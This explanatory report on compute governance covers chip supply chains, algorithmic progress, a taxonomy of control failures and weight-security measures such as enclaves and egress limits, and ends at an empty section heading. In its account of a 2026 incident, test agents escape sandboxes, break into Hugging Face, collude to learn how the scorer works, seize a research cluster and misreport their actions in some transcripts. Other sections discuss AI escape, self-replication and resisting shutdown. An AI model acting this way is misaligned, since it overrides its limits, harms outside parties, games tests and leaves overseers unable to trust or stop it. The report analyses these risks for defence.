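# The separate problems of compute governance, and which controls address which failures

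## What compute governance is and why computing power can be controlled

Compute governance is the use of rules and technical controls on computing power to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both processing power and what supplies it: specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the cloud services that rent them out. A government may want to know who is training a very capable AI model, to keep chips from a rival state, or to stop a training run it considers dangerous. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) sort such aims into visibility (seeing who develops what), allocation (influencing who gets compute, and for what) and enforcement. They argue that chips are easier to watch and to withhold than any other input to AI.

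### How developers train and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, in which a very large collection of numbers, called weights, determines the output for a given input. Training is the search for good values for the weights. The developer's software feeds the network one example after another (for a language model, mostly text from the internet), compares each prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train. Models like GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as many, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues.

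No single chip could do this in a useful time. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator (a chip built for AI arithmetic), at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even at that speed, which real chips fall well short of, one H100 would need about 1,600 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 20,000 perfectly coordinated H100s would need about a month. Developers therefore connect thousands of accelerators into a cluster, with networking fast enough for them to work on one model at once. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, so a cluster of that size needs a data centre, an industrial building with its own power supply.

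Post-training follows the main training run, which is called pre-training. The developer trains the model further on smaller and more carefully chosen material, or rewards it for good answers, to make it follow instructions or reason through problems. This can change what the model can do while using little compute. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute. For the newest reasoning models, the share is mostly unknown to outsiders because developers publish so little about it.

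Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running a single copy of the finished model, which is called inference, takes a cluster of only a few. The weights of the leading openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so anyone with that file and a few suitable chips can run the model.

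Inference still uses a lot of compute in total, because companies serve millions of users at once. By 2021, Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90% of its AI workload. Final training runs also account for only a minority of the compute developers use for research and development, according to a March 2026 newsletter item listed in *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The rest goes to experiments and other work around the final run, so a cap on single training runs would leave a good deal of computing uncovered.

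### One chip, from design to rental

An accelerator starts as a design, most likely at Nvidia, an American company that held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in the figures that Sastry and colleagues collected. The American government can restrict whom Nvidia sells to. Designers would also have to build any counter or off-switch into the silicon at this stage, years before a customer sees the chip.

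Nvidia doesn't make its own chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, a figure that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats. To print a chip's finest features, TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The high-bandwidth memory that goes into the package comes from a few suppliers. A government with authority over any of these firms can cut off a buyer, and because so few factories make the chips, an inspector could count them as they leave. Barnett judges counting them there considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

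The next stage is the sale, when the finished chip goes to the buyer, often through a server maker and distributors. Export-licensing offices and customs services can act at this point, but their control weakens quickly afterward. The American export rules depend on someone being able to check who ends up using the chip, but Ansari notes that they provide no means of checking. Smuggled chips leave few formal records.

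Most accelerators end up in large data centres. Building one takes planning permission and an allocation of electricity, so local authorities and grid operators know about it early and can refuse it. The owner may use the chips itself, as Meta and Google do, or rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China. The customer, perhaps an AI start-up in another country, uses the chips over the internet.

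That leaves the cloud provider as the last party able to step in. Its billing records show how many chips of what type a customer uses and for how long, even where it can't see the code. It can also close the account, which Ansari describes as a widely used power. A developer that owns its chips has no provider to monitor it or cut it off, and a customer that one provider turns away can try another provider or another jurisdiction.

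### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable, and processing time taken by one user is unavailable to anyone else. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated in very few firms. They rate compute "high" on all four properties, and rate no other input (data, algorithms or human talent) "high" on any of them.

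Data and algorithms are hard to control because they are information. Once a researcher has published a method, anyone can download the paper and share it easily, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Trained model weights can be copied in the same way, so they are nearly undetectable, although the hardware used to train them can be detected. Talent is scarce, but it is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it.

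The four properties do not hold equally well. Satellite images can show a data centre, and by one estimate in the Sastry paper, there were only about 140 data centres of 100 megawatts or more in 2023. But an owner could hide a facility underground or inside another industrial site, and most data centres house general-purpose machines, so finding the building doesn't reveal what runs inside it. A cluster's computing capacity is easy to work out from its hardware, but regulators mostly rely on the developer to tell them how much compute a particular training run used. Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

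The industry could become less concentrated. Most of the market shares above date from 2020 to 2023, but in August 2026 Barnett still described the supply chain as extremely concentrated and expected new manufacturing methods to take decades to mature.

All four also describe large quantities of compute, whereas a single accelerator in an office is easy to overlook. The case for compute governance therefore depends on the further premise that the AI models worth worrying about need large clusters.

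### The main limit: the same ability for less compute

That premise weakens every year because researchers keep finding better network designs, training methods and data, which lower the compute needed to reach a given ability. This is usually called algorithmic progress, though some of it is progress in data. At a rate of 3× a year, a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute.

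Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how such an estimate comes about. They first put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b

where k is the return on extra compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Families of models built to the same recipe at different sizes give k, about 0.168 on average. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed C therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is k, which rests on three generations of Meta's Llama models. The second generation alone would give 4× a year and the third 20×, and the researchers say they distrust the third but have no strong reason to leave it out.

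Other methods widen the range of estimates. Gundlach used a public contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* identified the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and averaged the trends using subjective weights. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works.) Anson Ho, an author of the Rosetta Stone paper, surveyed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and added his own guess.

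| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small model, fixed size and data | 1.6× (about 2.2× with better data) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models at a given benchmark score | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, leading models | 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's own guess) | All training, including post-training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |
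| MIRI | Training, catching up with existing abilities | about 60× |

The studies don't all measure the same thing, and they aren't fully independent. MIRI's figure, for example, uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Epoch AI gives the median from that exercise as 16× and its author's overall guess as 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Some of the lower estimates are close to each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate that pre-training requirements halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.7× a year, which is close to the rate for inference. "Several times a year" seems a fair reading, but anything more exact depends on which study one trusts.

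The differences matter a great deal for policy because they compound. Suppose that training some dangerous model takes 100,000 accelerators today, and that the chips and the length of the run stay the same. After three years at 1.6× a year, the job would take about 24,000 accelerators, and at 3× about 3,700. At 10× it would take 100, which would fit in a few racks, and at 60× less than one. Projecting 60× over three years stretches a short run of data very far, but even at rates in the middle of the range, training such a model would no longer require a facility large enough to spot from the air.

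*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the largest gains in algorithmic efficiency grow with the size of the training run. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, a developer confined to a small cluster would miss much of the benefit, which would help regulators. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about modern models extrapolate five orders of magnitude beyond that.

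In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example kept 97% of the larger model's abilities while using about 3% of that model's training compute. Someone must train the large model first, so distillation does more to spread existing abilities than to create new ones.

Whether all this defeats compute governance depends on which danger a regulator wants to prevent. Heim and colleagues argue that as long as more compute keeps producing more capable models, the most capable ones will come from a few rich developers whom governments can regulate through their chips. Spending so far supports this argument. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023. But if the danger is a fixed ability, such as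 helping a novice make a biological weapon, a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. AlphaFold 2 shows that a specialised model can be very good at its task with little compute, even when it is first developed.

To keep covering models of a given ability, then, the controls have to apply to smaller amounts of compute each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either cover more compute over time or cover a large amount from the start. Barnett thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also need limits on AI research. He writes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

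### What is law and what is proposal

Few compute rules are in force in late 2026. The EU places extra duties on general-purpose models above a threshold of training compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and a further rule on these exports followed in November 2026. A 2023 US order required developers to report very large training runs and clusters, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari classifies meters and off-switches inside chips as still at the research stage. An international chip registry and a treaty with data centre inspections have only been proposed.

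## How the problem divides into separate failures

The rules and proposals just described address different problems. An export ban may keep chips from a rival state, but it does not stop a model's weights from leaking out of a legal data centre. Dividing the subject into parts makes such gaps easier to find, but there is no agreed way to divide it. Sastry and colleagues write in a footnote that they know of no standard taxonomy and reached their own by trial and error.

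### Three published divisions

The Sastry categories of visibility, allocation and enforcement are capacities that a government gains, and they cover more than preventing harm. Allocation, for example, includes subsidised computing for poorer countries, and a "compute reserve" that would buy up new chips and release them slowly or quickly to set the pace of AI progress. Sastry et al. acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a government that withholds chips from a rule-breaker is using allocation to enforce. A bigger drawback is that the categories don't distinguish between adversaries. A chip registry counts as visibility whether the worry is a smuggler or a hostile state, though the two would evade it in different ways. The paper covers harm done by the controls themselves in a separate chapter on risks, outside the three capacities.

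Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, divide the problem by the stage of AI activity that an authority has to restrict, namely training, inference or post-training. They list 35 interventions, from tracking chip shipments to tracking researchers, and mark which stages each one helps to restrict. This division captures well how the authority's task changes over time. Until someone has trained a dangerous model, the authority can concentrate on large training clusters, but afterwards it has to watch inference as well. However, inference includes both a company running a forbidden job on its own registered cluster and an AI system running copies of itself on hacked servers, which call for quite different controls. The paper deals with rogue AI systems mainly in an appendix on emergency shutdown.

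Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by function. Monitoring finds out what chips are doing, verification proves claims about them, and enforcement constrains or punishes. Separating monitoring from verification is useful because a cloud provider's records may satisfy its own government while a rival government has little reason to trust them. The distinction between verification and enforcement is less convincing, because Ansari puts a licence that halts the chip on expiry under verification but puts remote disablement, which can work through the same kind of licence, under enforcement.

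Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers: commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. For firms and non-state groups, he wants cheating to cost more than compliance. For states, he wants it to leave evidence that an inspector can find later. The tiers don't include AI systems, and the standard for states fits them badly. An AI system has no laboratory in which to open a chip, so it would presumably attack software, much as a firm would. But it may already be running inside the facility, and later evidence is little help if the system has copied itself elsewhere by the time an inspector finds it.

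Some work starts from what could go wrong. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) matches chip features to risks. For example, it matches location verification to the risk that malicious groups divert chips to their own facilities. Barnett comes closest to a full division by failure, describing 15 pathways in four groups: failures to track or monitor hardware, erosion of training limits, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. But his subject is how governments could lose the option of restraining AI later, so five of the pathways are political, such as lobbying by AI companies, and only one concerns an AI system that operates on its own.

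### Eight failures

The list below is this text's own arrangement. It draws on the work above but follows none of it exactly.

| Failure | Adversary | What needs protecting | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | An AI system, or a thief who takes its weights | The weights, and the boundary around the model | No usable copy of the weights gets out, and the model acts only inside its permitted environment |
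| Resource acquisition | An AI system | Chips, money and accounts | No AI system obtains enough unauthorised compute to run or to grow |
| Training beyond a limit | A firm or a state | The limit on training compute | The authority stops any run over the limit before it finishes |
| Dangerous use or alteration of existing models | Anyone with access to a model | The public, and the model's safeguards | Nobody can put the model to prohibited work or train its safeguards away |
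| Diversion | A smuggler, or a customer acting for a barred one | The allocation of chips and of remote access | Barred users get too little compute for the purpose the rule is aimed at |
| Concealment | A state, or a firm it shelters | The authority's count of chips, data centres and factories | Undeclared capacity is too small for a prohibited run, and other states can confirm this |
| Inability to stop | Whoever runs the computation, human or AI | The power to halt it | Every copy or job stops in time to prevent serious harm |
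| Abuse of the controls | The regulator, or an intruder who takes over its tools | Users' privacy, and the independence of rivals and other states | The holder can use the controls only for the agreed purpose, and nobody else can use them at all |

The conditions in the last column differ in kind. Preventing escape leaves almost no room for error, because one complete copy of the weights is enough to make more. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves more during the run, and the developer could extract the weights more easily than an outsider could.

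How much diversion or concealment is tolerable depends on what else has gone wrong. Suppose smugglers deliver 500 accelerators to a barred buyer. That is far too few for a frontier training run of 10,000 chips or more. But if the buyer also has the weights of a finished model, and each copy needs four accelerators, the same shipment can run 125 copies. An export-control office could reasonably ignore a leak of that size only until a dangerous model exists.

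A state can fail the test for concealment even if it hides nothing. Its rivals need to be able to check that it has no large stock of untracked chips, but a military site closed to inspectors looks much the same from outside whether or not it contains any.

This report counts theft of weights by a foreign intelligence service as escape, even though the model does nothing, because the thing to protect is the same. A smuggled chip in a secret data centre involves both diversion and concealment, because the wrong party holds it and the authority doesn't know where it is. The list leaves out algorithmic progress and political opposition because neither is a breach of the controls, though both make several of the failures harder to prevent.

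### Stages and alternative routes

Some of these failures do lasting damage only in combination. An escaped model persists only if its weights get out, it finds chips to run on, and it survives attempts to switch it off. A defence that held completely at any one of these stages would be enough to stop it.

Within a stage, the adversary usually has the advantage because it needs only one of several routes to work. To get chips, an escaped model might rent them with stolen money, break into somebody's servers, or persuade a person to open an account for it. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms strictly check customers' identities or require proof that they are human. These checks make it harder for the model to rent chips and earn money, but they don't prevent it from hacking servers. For that, Barnett and colleagues suggest a large-scale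 search for security holes before an attacker finds them.

Old chips can also provide a way around controls on new ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that new accelerators should be able to attest to what they are, and that the most capable models should run only on attested installations. It concedes that a significant share of the world's compute will lie outside any such scheme during the transition, but argues that governing newly made chips is enough because the ungoverned share will shrink. That is a fair answer if the worry is a rival state's growing stock of chips, but a weaker one if it is an escaped model, which needs only a few chips and could use old ones.

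Closing one route can still be worthwhile when the others are worse for the adversary. A model of about a terabyte would probably run very slowly on a botnet, a network of hijacked personal computers, so forcing it off rented accelerators would probably slow it down even if it kept running.

Some failures can happen without the others. A firm can exceed a training limit in its own data centre without using smuggled chips, and an AI system can do harm without escaping. Sastry and colleagues point out that a model used only inside the company that built it may have easier access to private code and data, including its own weights. Preventing escape would not by itself make that model safe.

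Failures can also make one another more likely, and some are much harder to undo than others. Barnett tabulates both for his 15 pathways. He classes the creation and release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but subverted monitoring and refused inspections as reversible. He concludes that governments should stop such models from being trained, which he thinks is far easier than containing them afterwards. But he admits that nobody can say what a model will be able to do before it exists. If a regime relied on controls at the training stage alone, it would have no other safeguard when a model's abilities were misjudged.

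### When the adversary is an AI system

Suppose a developer trains a model within the legal limit, and it turns out that the model can, without human help, obtain computing power, copy itself and resist shutdown. Researchers call this autonomous replication and adaptation. Barnett notes that a system could have these abilities and spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm, but suppose this one is dangerous.

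The developer obeyed the training limit, so that limit can do nothing more. The next barrier is the one around the weights. The model could send them out over the network, trick an employee into moving them, or find a copy that the developer has stored carelessly. It could also stay where it is and use the developer's chips for unauthorised work. A limit on outgoing data would not stop this, because the weights have not escaped, but the model would still be acting outside its permitted environment.

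If the weights do get out, the model needs a few suitable chips for its first copy, and then money or stolen access for each further one. Earlier human failures matter here because the owner of a smuggled or undeclared cluster has good reasons not to ask who the customers are or report them, so chips that slipped past an export control years before could end up running the model. Anyone who finds the weights could also train away any remaining safeguards, and a sufficiently capable model might retrain itself.

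The authorities then have to find the hardware and switch it off. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the system by its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. If all the copies are in data centres, they think shutting them down would be relatively straightforward technically. If the model has spread across personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down.

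The wrong person or AI system could also take over the controls. Sastry and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might manipulate a mechanism that disables chips remotely. A switch built to stop an escaped model could then let that model disable other people's computers.

### When the adversary is a state

Suppose a state has signed a treaty forbidding training runs above some limit and decides to carry one out anyway. It needs enough chips out of the inspectors' sight, people who can do the work, and time to finish before other states react.

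A state running a secret AI programme could get chips in several ways. Barnett expects that some states would stockpile them before a ban took effect, or keep those in military data centres out of any tracking scheme. The state could also buy from smugglers, run an undeclared factory, or use its declared chips and deceive the monitors. Better customs enforcement addresses only the smuggling. Recruiting researchers may be harder than getting chips. Barnett observes that few people can meaningfully advance the most capable models, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. This would be much less of an obstacle if AI systems could do the research themselves.

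The state might also skip the big training run, steal the weights of a rival's model and adapt them to its own purposes with a modest amount of post-training. Monitoring only large runs under a treaty would not detect this. The rival's own security would have to prevent the theft, so the measures a country uses to stop its models from escaping also help protect other countries against treaty-breaking.

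A state has laboratories, and it also has physical possession of its chips, which an AI system usually lacks. Ansari thinks these laboratories could open a chip and edit its circuits, but that doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible. He worries more about a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacturing, which would be in every chip of a production run.

If the run is discovered, the other parties to the treaty can't directly shut it down. They can apply economic pressure or, in extreme cases, threaten force, but Barnett doubts that leaders would always commit to that in advance. A remote off-switch in every chip could stop the run, but most of the power to use it would lie with the few states that produce the chips, above all the United States, and Ansari expects many others to find that unacceptable. A state that feared having its chips switched off would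 have a strong reason to refuse inspections and build its own chip industry, which would make concealment harder to detect. Barnett's table contains a similar loop, in which states that distrust the monitoring refuse verification, and their refusal increases the danger from both subverted monitors and untracked chips.

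## Keeping AI models inside authorised data centres

The word "escape" covers two events that need different defences. In the first, a thief or an AI system copies a model's weights out of the facility where the developer keeps them. In the second, the weights stay in the facility, but the model acts on computers it has no permission to use.

Models can act at a distance because developers now connect them to tools. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, with software that treats some of the model's text as commands. The accelerators produce the text, a separate computer carries out the commands, and the results go back to the model as input. If that computer can reach the internet, so can the model, even though its weights never leave the accelerators.

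Controls on compute are much more useful against the copying of a model than against a model that attacks outside systems from its own data centre. The weights of a leading model are a very large file, so a data centre can slow their transfer, and a copy is useless without suitable chips to run it. A model attacking from its own data centre needs neither a large transfer nor new chips. An inspector who counted the accelerators, checked their location and confirmed that they were running an approved model would find nothing wrong, even during the attack.

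A developer can halt a misbehaving agent by stopping the job, though any programs the agent has installed elsewhere may keep running. If the model file has been copied, stopping the original job does not affect the copy.

### Enclaves for the weights

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, has drafted a standard for protecting weights against the most capable intelligence services. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It also counts a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. The first draft has no measures specifically for that case, but the task force expects the defences against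 states to cover much of it.

The design has two layers. The outer one is a network with no connection to the outside world, on which a company develops its models and uses them internally. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which contain the machines that need direct access to the weights for training, inference or research on the model's workings. Only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Code that a model writes for its own experiments runs on a confined machine outside the enclave.

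Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Transfers too large for the permitted data rate must use encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres. They speculate that sites could instead train separately and exchange updates once a day by carrying disks between them. A developer that has planned its next model around several linked sites would have a strong reason to resist the rule.

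Limits on the network can't stop someone from carrying a model out on a disk, so the standard also covers buildings and staff. At least two cleared people must be present in the protected areas at all times, anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort, and the operator must remove or disable all wireless equipment. The draft's open questions include whether a private company can vet its employees well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

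No developer is obliged to do any of this. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach the standard by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on buildings and hardware because companies can't add them at short notice. Security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, but according to the acknowledgments, contributing did not imply endorsement.

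The design also suits only some uses of a model. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that gets most of the value of its best model from automating its own research. A network without outside connections can't serve the public, so a model on sale to millions of customers would have to run somewhere else, under weaker protection.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave the enclave. The time needed to move a file is its size divided by the permitted rate:

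t = S / R

Sending a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) out of a data centre takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

| Permitted rate | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9.3 days |

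Compressing the file would reduce these times, so the real margin is smaller than the table suggests. Algorithmic progress also reduces the margin if developers can fit the same abilities into smaller models, because a smaller file takes less time to transfer under the same limit.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, because an intruder who has taken over a machine can change its software settings. A physical limit on the connection holds even if nobody has noticed the intrusion. They still ask for traffic monitoring and tests of the boundary, because a slow leak will eventually get the model out if nobody looks for it.

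The approach assumes that the model's legitimate output is far smaller than its weights. That is plausible for a research group. One megabit a second is 125,000 bytes, or roughly 20,000 words of plain English, every second, which is more than any team of researchers could read. But a public service that sends text to a million people at once, at 200 characters a second each, would legitimately send out 1.6 gigabits a second, or a terabyte every 83 minutes. A limit of 1 megabit a second would be enough for only 625 of those users. Images and video would reach the limit sooner.

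A company can stay under the cap by sending out less data. The draft's suggestions include removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results inside the enclave, and releasing only a general plan for a less capable model to carry out. Thiergart and colleagues say that other controls are needed instead where the outputs are not much smaller than the weights.

The cap does little to protect other secrets. A description of a better training method might fill only a few pages, which could be sent out in a fraction of a second at any rate in the table. A rival could also distil the model from the outputs that the company lets through. The standard lists research and outputs among the things to protect, but the isolated network and control over who sees them have to provide that protection.

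This looks like the hardware defence closest to use, since it acts at the edge of the enclave and doesn't depend on a new generation of accelerators. The draft leaves companies to work out the rate themselves from the size of their models and the attackers they expect.

### Attestation and encrypted execution

An accelerator normally takes instructions from a host, the ordinary server it is plugged into. Whoever controls the host may be able to read the accelerator's memory, including the model's weights. The standard therefore calls for chips that prevent the host from accessing their memory.

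The manufacturer puts a secret identity key into each chip. When the chip starts up, it records which firmware (its built-in control software) it has loaded and signs that record with a protected key. The computer that holds the weights checks this signed record, called an attestation, before it sends anything. It sends the weights encrypted, and the chip blocks the host (the computer it is installed in) from the relevant memory before decrypting them. The chip encrypts its results before the host can see them. Because a large model is spread over many chips, the connections between them need encryption too.

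Current chips do part of this. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators offer confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues note that the chips' memory isolation and code checks rely on a protected area of the host's main processor. Commercial designs also are not designed to resist physical attacks, and they cannot prevent a series of individually approved operations from adding up to a leak. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the dependence on the main processor. New security features take years to get into a chip, so the Task Force lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

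The lack of physical protection matters mainly when the attacker is a state, because an AI system would have to exploit gaps in software. Attestation and encryption don't restrain an approved model that misbehaves while running normally, because the chip would correctly report that it was running approved code.

### Binding a model to approved chips

The same components could make a stolen file useless, however many accelerators the thief owns. The developer would store the weights only in encrypted form and release the key only to chips that prove they are on an approved list. This would be a valuable second barrier because it would still hold if the egress limit failed.

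Binding protects the weights only while they are encrypted. A chip has to decrypt them to compute with them, and a copy taken at that point would run on any suitable hardware, as would a copy from a research machine where somebody had left the weights unencrypted. Binding therefore depends on the chip protections above and on the developer's care with its keys. That care is harder to maintain during research, when many people and programs need to work with the weights, than when a finished model only answers questions.

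A stronger version would build the lock into the chips, so that they couldn't run any model without permission. A thief then couldn't use even a decrypted copy, provided every chip they could get had the lock, but accelerators already in use don't have it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists a related proposal called single-instance enforcement, which would presumably let only one copy of a model run at a time. Binding is further from use than an egress limit because it needs reliable attestation first and, in its stronger form, the replacement of most of the world's chips.

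### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove that it has exploited the flaw. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from an internal package store that was connected to it.

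According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents exploited flaws in the package store from 8 July to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. They ran code on 41 of its servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sold to customers, played a smaller part.

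OpenAI also let in two investigators from METR, which tests AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and the investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

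The published evidence suggests that the agents' actions reached beyond OpenAI's facilities but that the model weights stayed inside. In OpenAI's account, the agents sent commands and moved credentials, code and datasets over the network while the models ran on the company's own systems. Cheating on a test didn't require a copy of the model anywhere else. However, OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), does not explicitly state that no weights left. METR can't settle the point either, because its investigation ended at 13 July and did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

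That break-in came closer to the access a weight thief would want. By 19 July, agents had full administrator control of a research cluster and had reached credentials for other internal services. OpenAI afterwards moved the research model's checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every job that used this family of models, but on 29 July it found one more checkpoint in use and stopped it. Such a delay would make it hard for a company to assure an inspector that it knows where every copy of its models is.

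The table applies the controls to the attack on Hugging Face. The entries are inferences from how each control works, not findings by the investigators.

| Control | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Egress limit sized to protect weights | Almost none, since commands are tiny |
| Attestation and encrypted execution | None, since the chips and models were approved |
| Binding weights to approved chips | None, since the models never needed other chips |
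| Network with no outside connection | Would have closed the route to Hugging Face, but not stopped misconduct inside OpenAI |
| Monitoring, with authority to stop the job | Could have ended it early |

At a limit of 1 megabit a second, a terabyte would take about three months to send. The same limit would still let through 125 messages of 1,000 characters every second, and an attack made up of commands needs little more than that.

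Cutting the connection completely would have been more effective. OpenAI had kept one indirect route open because some work needed software packages or web pages. The SL5 design would instead bring outside material into a separate staging area and screen it before it entered the network. This is slower, and the agents could still have found one another and attacked internal machines, as they did at OpenAI. But they could not have reached another company's servers without also finding a way out of the disconnected network.

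The incident also suggests how long a company can take to notice a breach, and an egress limit has to hold for longer than that. Agents had got online without permission by 26 May, and an internal team saw instances of this at around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, 55 days after the first breach. The breakout of 8 July alone went on for 11 days before the alert that led to its discovery.

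Suppose an intruder had been copying out a terabyte of weights over those 11 days. At 10 megabits a second, the intruder would have finished before the alert. At 1 megabit a second, they would have copied about 12% of the file, and only about 59% even after 55 days. The comparison is rough, since a company would presumably watch an enclave more closely than a test environment. But it suggests that a transfer limit that delays theft by only a week or two would be too high unless detection becomes much faster.

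OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates the system's effectiveness somewhat, because OpenAI ran the test itself, after improving the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale inaccuracies about what the agent had done. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but the difference is a good reason to want some limits in hardware, which do not depend on accurate logs.

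Keeping a model's weights inside authorised data centres would not stop a model that can do harm without leaving. Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, thinks the next serious case may be of this kind. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she expects that leading agents will probably be able within six months to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then interfere with the company's monitoring and draw in newer models. This is a personal forecast, and her further step from such an operation to a takeover of the company and beyond is much more speculative.

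### Models with published weights

None of these defences protects a model once its developer has published the weights. Encrypting the weights later, or binding them to approved chips, would affect only new copies. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Free software can run reduced versions of many of them on a home computer, where no cloud provider sees what they do.

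Most of those models are far less capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Once a developer has published such a model, security measures can no longer keep its weights inside authorised data centres. Controls on compute can still restrict how many copies run and on whose chips, and regulators can set rules for those who adapt or deploy the model.

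## Stopping AI systems from acquiring computing power

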